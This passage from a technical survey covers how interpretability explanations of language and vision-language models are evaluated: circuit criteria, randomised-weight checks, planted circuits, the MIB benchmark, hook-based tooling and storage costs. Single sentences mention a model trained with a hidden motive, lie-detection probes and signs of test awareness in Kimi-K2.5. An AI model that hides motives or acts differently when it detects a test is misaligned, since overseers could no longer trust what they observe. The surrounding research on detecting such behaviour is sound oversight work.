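- It is minimal if every head matters. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K clearly changes the circuit's performance.

In a hypothetical model, attention heads A and B can each supply the right name. The logit difference is 4 with either head alone and 0 with neither. A third head, D, does nothing.

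| Circuit | Logit difference (full model: 4) | After removing A from circuit and model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Circuit 0, model 4 | Faithful and minimal, but incomplete |
| A and B | 4 | Circuit 4, model 4 | Meets all three criteria |
| A, B and D | 4 | Circuit 4, model 4 | Faithful and complete, but not minimal |

GPT-2 has backups like B. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

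The full circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1, which makes it better if judged on faithfulness alone. But the simpler circuit was much easier to prove incomplete, because removing the same group of heads from both hurt its performance far more than the model's.

Completeness is hard to test because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced only small gaps for the full circuit, but a search that picked heads one at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The full circuit is therefore also incomplete.

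Averages can also hide errors. A circuit that scores 6 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half has the same average as a model that always scores 4.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three criteria to a circuit for learning from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the full model's margin, while a set of 189 did better than the full model. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, doing better also counts against faithfulness, because the circuit must be missing something that lowers the full model's performance.

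### Randomising the weights

Everything a model has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of image classifiers, either layer by layer or all at once, and compared the maps before and after.

For a model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. Input times gradient can be less sensitive to the weights. If the input is (5, 0), the second score is zero whatever the weights are, so a map of the scores' sizes always highlights the first input. A picture of a bright object on a black background could produce the same effect.

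Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did badly on the original test because its maps barely changed when the model's weights were randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that this result depends on the test images. When the test used images with two objects and models trained to classify only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random model. So a method can fail because of the test images, and passing shows only that its maps depend on the weights in some way.

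Randomizing the language model's weights would be a useful test for AtMan. Its similarity rule compares visual tokens before they enter the language model, so it would still group similar patches. If the maps still outlined objects, part of AtMan's benchmark score would not depend on what the language model had learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model explained 100 features from each SAE and then had to recognise, from each explanation, which words in other texts activated the feature.

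For the larger models, trained and random versions scored similarly, which agrees with what Ye and colleagues found for neurons. The test can produce a bad score, though. Scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent embedding.

Like random neurons, SAE features from a random model can respond consistently to particular words. Heap and colleagues measured each feature's specificity by the entropy of its activation across tokens. A feature that fires on one word has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four words has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but in random models it stayed lower. They claim only that a high average explanation score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models,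 not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

Some measures distinguish sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a trained model from those for a model with random weights better than automated explanations do. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares the two using Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs did much better when a probe could use only a few features, but only slightly better on automated explanations. The random model's SAEs did better on a test of whether changing the features for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected.

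In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They fixed these parts at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest on Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In the least restricted version, though, each feature direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. A vector of length 1 can meet this condition and still have a learned component of length 0.6, so these features are far from fully random.

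### Planting a known mechanism

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer by building a network around a mechanism they already know. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 feature directions in vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that selects the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered only 43%, most of them common ones.

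A program called Tracr can translate a simple algorithm directly into transformer weights, which produces a model with a known circuit. But *InterpBench* (2024) points out that most of these weights are zero and that the models have no superposition, so a tool that works on them might fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench therefore trains transformers to follow the algorithm, rewarding them when swapping an internal state between two inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. These models also contain a known circuit, but their weights are more like those of ordinary models.

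Anthropic's model with a hidden motive is a looser version of this test, since the researchers planted a behaviour but not the circuit that produces it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established way yet exists to get provably correct circuits for real transformers. Success on a planted circuit is good evidence that a tool can work, but the planted circuit may be tidier than anything in GPT-J or Gemma.

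### Predicting a new result

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts the result of an experiment that wasn't used to develop it. Wang and colleagues' circuit finds the right name by detecting which name has already appeared twice and picking the other one. They reasoned that repeating the other name as well should cause the model to make mistakes. In one of their prompts, John and Mary go to a store, an added sentence mentions Mary again, and John then gives someone milk.

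GPT-2 now gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases. In a control where the extra sentence repeated John instead, it did so in only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the problem. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit, and that the new prompts also changed what some heads attended to in ways their analysis didn't cover. The result therefore supports the idea that GPT-2 detects repeated names, but is weaker evidence about the 26 individual heads.

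*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether such circuits still work on differently worded sentences. One method found a circuit with 5% of GPT-2's connections. Its faithfulness was 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on three-person sentences. If 1 means a perfect match, as it usually does, the circuit was already poor at the original task, so the drop shows little about how well a good circuit would transfer.

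### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Studies of new tools often choose their own tasks and measures, which makes the tools hard to compare. To fix this, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, along with a small model that contains a planted circuit. The tasks are:

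- choosing the right name, as in Wang and colleagues' study
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt
- school science questions from a test called ARC
- recalling a city's country, continent or language (only for tests of individual variables)

One part of MIB tests whether a method can find a circuit. With m for the logit difference between two possible answers, the faithfulness of a circuit is

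f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m_empty is the value when every part of the model receives activations from a different prompt. This is the same calculation as the share restored in activation patching, with 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. MIB calculates f for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections, and reports two scores. CPR is the area under the resulting curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1.

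Circuits that outperform the model get a higher CPR. The best CPR for choosing names with Gemma was 3.20, so on average the circuits had more than three times the effect of the full model. CMD is therefore the better measure of whether a circuit matches the model. The table shows CMD for the names task, where lower is better, and AUROC for finding the planted connections, where higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

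| Method | GPT-2 (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Planted circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate of the patching effect | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Same, averaged over several inputs between the two prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Same, averaged over several internal activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
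| Learned mask over the connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of connected vectors, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that averaging gradients over inputs worked best overall. Exact patching did worse than its approximation on Qwen and worse than chance on the planted circuit. This may be partly because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures one connection at a time, so it can miss backup connections.

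Results on the planted circuit don't always match those on real models. The method without interventions did about as well as the gradient methods on the planted circuit, but much worse on GPT-2 and Qwen. With only one planted circuit, it's hard to say which result is more typical.

CMD also hardly penalises failures in very small circuits. A method whose circuits were useless with up to 2% of the connections and perfect from 5% upwards would still score about 0.03. People can read only small circuits, so the difference between scores of 0.01 and 0.03 could matter more than it appears to.

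The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a hidden state. For 17 + 25, a pupil would carry a 1 and get 42. If the carry came from 30 + 47, where there is none, the answer would be 32. Researchers copy the supposed carry variable between these two runs of the model and check whether it also answers 32. These are the percentages of correct predictions for Llama, averaged over layers:

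| Where the method looks for the variable | City's country | Position of the right choice | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this test | 58 | 77 | 54 |
| Single numbers in the hidden state | 53 | 66 | 47 |
| SAE features | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Whole hidden state | 47 | 46 | 35 |

The trained directions come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which had an advantage because it learned from the same kind of intervention that the test uses. The single numbers had no such advantage over the SAE features, because in both cases training only chose which ones to swap. Yet the SAE features did no better than the single numbers, another disappointing result for SAEs after the comparison with linear probes.

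The low scores for the carry don't necessarily mean that the methods failed, because Llama may not carry a 1 at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a last digit that it computes separately.

Later in 2025, four teams submitted methods to a competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining four circuit-finding methods raised CPR on GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 for the method Mueller and colleagues had preferred. CMD stayed at 0.03. Another team lowered CMD on GPT-2 to 0.02 by ignoring connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. For Llama on multiple-choice questions, however, this method's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

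The gains for individual variables were larger. One team raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70% by adding non-linear functions to DAS, but the version it tested on the carry showed no gain. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't contain. Running it on a model with random weights would be a good control, because any success there would have to come from the method.

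### No comparable benchmark for vision-language models

MIB covers only text, and there seems to be no comparable benchmark for vision-language models (VLMs). VLM researchers still mostly choose their own models, pictures and measures. Human outlines of objects are a shared standard for judging heat maps, but they can't show whether a map is faithful.

The five matched text and image tasks that Nikankin, Arad and colleagues ran on three vision-language models (VLMs) would be a good starting point for testing explanations of such models. Making pairs of pictures that differ in only one property would be the harder part. A text prompt can change by a single word, but editing an object in a picture can alter many visual tokens because vision encoders mix information between patches. A planted circuit would also have to connect the vision encoder to the language model.

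### Several explanations can fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense.

Researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. One algorithm for this is "a or b, but not both". Another is "a without b, or b without a". The two algorithms have the same outputs but different intermediate steps. For example, if both inputs are 1, both algorithms give 0, but in the first "a or b" is true and "not both" is false, while in the second both parts are false.

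The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of about 536 possible interpretations each. They also tested two algorithms by swapping internal states, as in MIB. They found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and a set of units in the network, including some for each algorithm.

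When the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because it left fewer units free. Large language models perform far more tasks, so counts from these tiny networks may exaggerate how many interpretations would fit a large model.

The 85 circuits also had to pass only a faithfulness test. Many would probably fail a completeness test, because a circuit that works by itself can still leave out parts that the full network uses. But a completeness test wouldn't remove the 159 matches, which had already passed a perfect intervention test.

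There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied how common the words were in a simple copying task and found circuits with different parts that carried out the same computation. This is less serious than finding two different algorithms, because a description of the mechanism could still be right even if the list of parts isn't unique.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should also be consistent across inputs for the same task and specific to that task. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, because unrelated tasks used largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific but varied from input to input. The level of detail a researcher chooses can therefore determine which of the two criteria a circuit fails.

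### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers reply that an explanation only needs to support correct predictions and successful interventions. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same motion, so physicists can use either without deciding which one is true.

This is a reasonable standard when the tests cover the way people will use the explanation. Suppose someone wants to stop a VLM from calling red traffic lights green, and changing certain heads fixes the problem on a large set of new pictures without causing other errors. Then it doesn't matter much whether changing a different set of heads would also have worked. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues could try every relevant swap, so either algorithm was safe for predicting the results of those swaps.

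Researchers can't run every test on a large model, so two explanations may agree on every prompt tried so far and disagree on the next one. In the invented example with heads A and B, the circuit with A alone predicts the normal output perfectly but wrongly predicts that removing A will destroy the answer. Choosing the smallest circuit would favour this mistaken explanation over the circuit with both heads.

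The reply also fails when someone wants to show that a model does not use certain information. Suppose a circuit reproduces a model's loan decisions without using the applicant's gender. Another circuit that does use gender might reproduce the same decisions, so the first circuit can't show that the model doesn't use it. A better test, which doesn't require a circuit, would be to change only the gender in many applications and check whether the decisions change.

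## Software, computing cost and access to model weights

The loan test needs only the model's answers, so anyone who can send loan applications to the model can run it. Patching a hidden state or training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also requires the model's weights, software that can read or change activations while the model runs, and enough memory and storage for the activations it records.

### How a hook reads or changes an activation

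Most interpretability software relies on hooks. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one part of a model. PyTorch, a widely used library for running neural networks, calls the function whenever that part finishes its computation and before the next part starts. In simplified code:

```
saved = {}

def hook(part, input, output):
    saved["layer 10"] = copy(output)    # read
    output[last_position, 42] = 0       # change
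    return output

handle = model.layers[10].attach(hook)
logits = model("A cabin on a")
handle.remove()
```

When the model reaches layer 10, the hook copies the hidden states at every position and then sets one number at the last position to zero. Layer 11 receives the altered version, so the logits reflect the change. For activation patching, the hook would insert a value saved from another run instead of zero. The last line removes the hook so that it doesn't also change the next run.

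*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The code runs the model on the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three MLP neurons in one layer to 10 at the last position. The model then outputs "lie" instead of "truth".

### Software for text models

TransformerLens is a library of hooks for the standard parts of a transformer. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic because he found little open software for examining a model's internals. He based much of it on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. For years the library reimplemented every architecture it supported, so adding a model took a lot of work and could introduce bugs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new design that attaches the hooks to the original Hugging Face code.

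By default, the old version adjusted a model's weights while loading them, for instance by merging part of layer normalisation into neighbouring matrices. The new version does this only if the user asks for it. The same prompt can therefore give different activations in the two versions, and an SAE or probe trained with the old version may not work properly with the new one.

Nnsight works with any PyTorch network. It records the researcher's changes as a graph of operations and runs them later with the model, which can be on someone else's computer. With one extra setting, nnsight sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps models loaded, including Llama 3.1 405B, which it splits across many GPUs. It runs the experiment and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep, which for a patching experiment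 could be one logit difference per prompt instead of gigabytes of hidden states. Many users share one copy of the model, and their interventions don't permanently change it. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, patching models with at least 3 billion parameters was faster through NDIF than on a researcher's own GPU allocation.

The LM Transparency Tool works backwards from a model's prediction. According to Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), it shows which paths from input to output matter and divides each block's contribution among its attention heads and MLP neurons. Users see a component only where it matters for the prediction, which helps in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

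The main open program for attribution graphs is *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It needs a model with ready-made transcoders. It builds and prunes the graph, displays it in a browser and lets users test it by changing features. It can run on Google Colab's free GPUs with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. CLT-Forge trains cross-layer transcoders, which these graphs can use. Neuronpedia requires no installation and lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions, steer models with them and generate graphs.

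### Software for images

LVLM-Interpret, by Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, has a chat window where users can upload a picture, edit it and ask about it. Users can select a word in the answer to see how much attention it gave to each image patch, for any head and layer, or select a patch to see which words attended to it.

The developers of one interpretability toolkit say it can work with any vision-language model (VLM) built on a transformer language model, but they demonstrated it on LLaVA. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) say in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* that every earlier interpretability toolkit for VLMs supported only one model. Their program, VLM-Lens, supports 16 VLMs and more than 30 variants. It saves the output of any chosen layer in a database. Its published description covers reading activations but not changing them.

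As a demonstration, Sheta and colleagues trained probes to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, such as what colour a small cylinder was. They also trained control probes on randomly shuffled answers to check how well a probe could do by memorising. The real probes were almost perfect on many question types for Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o, but only slightly better than the controls for LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, the probes received an average over all tokens, which can dilute the information about an object that covers only a few visual tokens, so LLaVA may contain more of this information than the test suggests.

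| Software | Main use | Supported or tested models | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3.0 | Read and change activations | About 9,000 models in 48 architectures | Yes, with LLaVA |
| nnsight | Same, locally or on NDIF | Any PyTorch model | Yes, if the model accepts them |
| LM Transparency Tool | Trace important paths | Transformer language models | No |
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs | Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3, GPT-OSS | Documented for text only |
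| CLT-Forge | Train cross-layer transcoders | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B | Tested on text only |
| Neuronpedia | Explore features, steer models | About 40 models | Mostly text |
| LVLM-Interpret | Attention and relevance maps | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes |
| VLM-Lens | Save activations | 16 VLMs and their variants | Yes |

### How much storage activations need

The hidden states for one prompt take up

storage = layers × positions × width × bytes per number

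Storing one 4,096-number vector for each token at each of 28 layers, with two bytes per number, takes 28 × 149 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 34 MB, for MAGMA's 149-token painting prompt. The activations of all the MLP neurons would add 137 MB and the attention patterns 20 MB.

Storing a model's activations is easy for one prompt but difficult for a whole corpus. The figures below are calculated from the models' dimensions rather than measured, and they include only the hidden states.

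| Input | GPT-J size (28 layers, width 4,096) | GPT-3 size (96 layers, width 12,288) |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.23 MB | 2.4 MB |
| The painting prompt, 149 tokens | 34 MB | 352 MB |
| One million such prompts | 34 TB | 352 TB |
| 300 million tokens | 69 TB | 708 TB |

Saving the activations from one layer of a GPT-3-sized model for 300 million tokens would take 7.4 TB, which is much more manageable than saving them from every layer. Researchers can also avoid storing activations by processing them as the model produces them, but they must then run the model again to reuse them.

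Training a cross-layer transcoder requires activations from every layer. Draye and colleagues report that activations for 300 million tokens from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 filled about 20 TB. This matches the size of one vector per layer, since 16 layers × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes × 300 million tokens is 19.7 TB. A transcoder needs both the input and the output of each MLP block, which would double the total, so the published figure may count only one of them. Storing each number in one byte and compressing the files reduced the total to about 4 TB, but the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%, so the transcoder learns to reproduce slightly wrong activations.

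Images make sequences much longer. In the MAGMA prompt, 97% of the positions belong to the painting. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens per picture, four times as many as MAGMA. In a model of the same dimensions, these tokens need four times the storage for hidden states and 16 times the storage for the attention patterns among them.

Video would take even more memory and computation. Suppose a model samples one frame per second and turns each into 256 visual tokens, as Gemma 3 does with an image. One minute of video then fills 15,360 positions. With GPT-J's dimensions, the hidden states would take 3.5 GB and the attention patterns 211 GB, about half of it zeros because positions can't attend to later ones. AtMan would need 15,360 extra runs to score every visual token separately. Models that merge similar frames or patches would need less, but a heat map couldn't separate the merged parts.

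### Which tools need gradients or training

| What the tool needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Forward passes only | Attention maps, logit lens, AtMan, ablation, activation patching |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients, Chefer's method, estimated patching effects |
| Training for each model | Probes, tuned lens, SAEs, transcoders, natural language autoencoders |

Forward passes need the least memory, so AtMan fits on smaller GPUs than Chefer's method, but a tool may need many passes. Patching every hidden state in the painting prompt would take 4,172 runs. A gradient estimate covers all of these states in only a few passes, but it uses more memory and is somewhat less accurate.

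The compute needed to train interpretability tools varies widely. A linear probe can have a few thousand weights, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires training two large language models. Yang and colleagues' transcoders for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 480 GPU hours to train. Attribution graphs require trained transcoders and gradients.

A trained tool fits only one model, and often only one layer, so a new model release can make it obsolete. Free collections of these tools, such as Gemma Scope 2, help because one group pays for the training and everyone else can use the result.

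### How large the models can be

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores 25%. Better open models were already available, so the team suggests that researchers used weaker ones partly because large models are difficult to run.

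Simple methods now work on some of the largest open models. *vLLM-Lens* (unrelated to VLM-Lens) adds hooks to vLLM, a fast program for running language models. Its code is in a UK government repository. Its developers tested three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. The test took less than four and a half minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 1.2 GPU hours.

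In its developers' test, *vLLM-Lens* was 8 times faster than ordinary Hugging Face code and 45 times faster than TransformerLens at saving one layer's activations while a 30-billion-parameter model generated text. But the developers had tuned it on the same cluster they used for the test, and a version of nnsight in development was equally fast on one GPU. *vLLM-Lens* is also less flexible, because by default it can read and change only the residual stream. Someone who wanted to ablate a single attention head would have to add that function or use another tool.

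The largest documented cases for open models get smaller as the tools become more complex:

| Method | Largest model | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or similar probes | Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | *vLLM-Lens* |
| Custom interventions | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues |
| SAEs | Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | Goodfire |
| Jacobian lens | Llama | 70 billion | Neuronpedia |
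| NLAs | Llama | 70 billion | Anthropic |
| Per-layer transcoders | Gemma 3 | 27 billion | *circuit-tracer* |
| Cross-layer transcoders | GPT-OSS | 20 billion | *circuit-tracer* |

The company Goodfire released the SAEs in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a summary by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital of a podcast with Goodfire's Eric Ho, mentions SAEs for models with 671 billion parameters, but a mention is weaker evidence than SAEs that other people can download and test.

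Work on images has used smaller models. Krojer and colleagues applied LatentLens to a 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, but both transcoder studies of vision-language models used the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Small models may lack the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. For example, *vLLM-Lens* cites 2026 work that found signs of test awareness in Kimi-K2.5 but not in smaller models.

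### Using AI agents to label features

Gemma Scope 2 offers a dictionary of 262,144 features for each of the 34 layers of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. That makes 8.9 million features for one position in each layer, such as the residual stream. Examining each for one minute would take a person about 71 years of full-time work.

Language models therefore write most of the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open pipeline that generates and scores explanations for SAE features. CLT-Forge can also collect the passages that activate each feature most and prepare prompts for a language model to describe them. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community.

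Newer systems explain neurons in steps. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to explain polysemantic neurons, which a single explanation often describes only partly. The first agent proposes broad explanations based on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly.

Transluce's *ADAG* automates the grouping that Yang and colleagues did by hand. It traces a circuit of MLP neurons in a Llama or Qwen model, groups neurons that activate and contribute in similar ways, and gives each group a description and a short label. Researchers can then steer the groups to test the labels.

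Automated grouping can treat every graph the same way and still produce wrong groups. A language model that sees only the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislabel it, as Ameisen and colleagues did at first with one of Claude's addition features. Automated scores may not catch such errors, since features from models with random weights can also score well. Checking the few labels that an important conclusion depends on could be a better use of people's time than reading thousands of ordinary ones.

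Agents can also help with programming. Larson is developing a tool that has Claude draft the code to support a new architecture in TransformerLens. *vLLM-Lens* found that coding agents could add new hooks fairly easily but had trouble understanding how vLLM itself works.

### What outsiders can study in closed models

Companies that keep their weights secret don't normally let outsiders attach hooks to their models. Outsiders can still run tests that need only inputs and outputs, such as covering part of a picture to see whether the answer changes.

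A company could give outside researchers more access to a model without releasing its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that commercial developers offer a service like NDIF, where an outside researcher sends an experiment and the company runs it. The company would still have to limit which values it returns, because large numbers of activations might help someone copy the model. Garcon already gives Anthropic's own researchers remote access to large models, but each user needs a separate copy of the model because the tool can run any code.

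For now, most evidence about the internals of closed models comes from their developers. Anthropic, for example, has studied features in Claude 3 Sonnet and the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and has run an NLA audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Other researchers can read the results but can't repeat the experiments on the same models.

Researchers outside Anthropic can try its methods on open models. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme made this easier by releasing circuit-tracer with Decode Research, an organisation that supports Neuronpedia. According to Anthropic, they have used it to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Success on these models shows that a method can work, but doesn't confirm a particular claim about Claude.

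A volunteer trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found that it described simple concepts surprisingly well but couldn't reproduce the rhyme planning seen in Claude. This failure is hard to interpret because the NLA may have missed the plan, or a model that small may not plan its rhymes at all.
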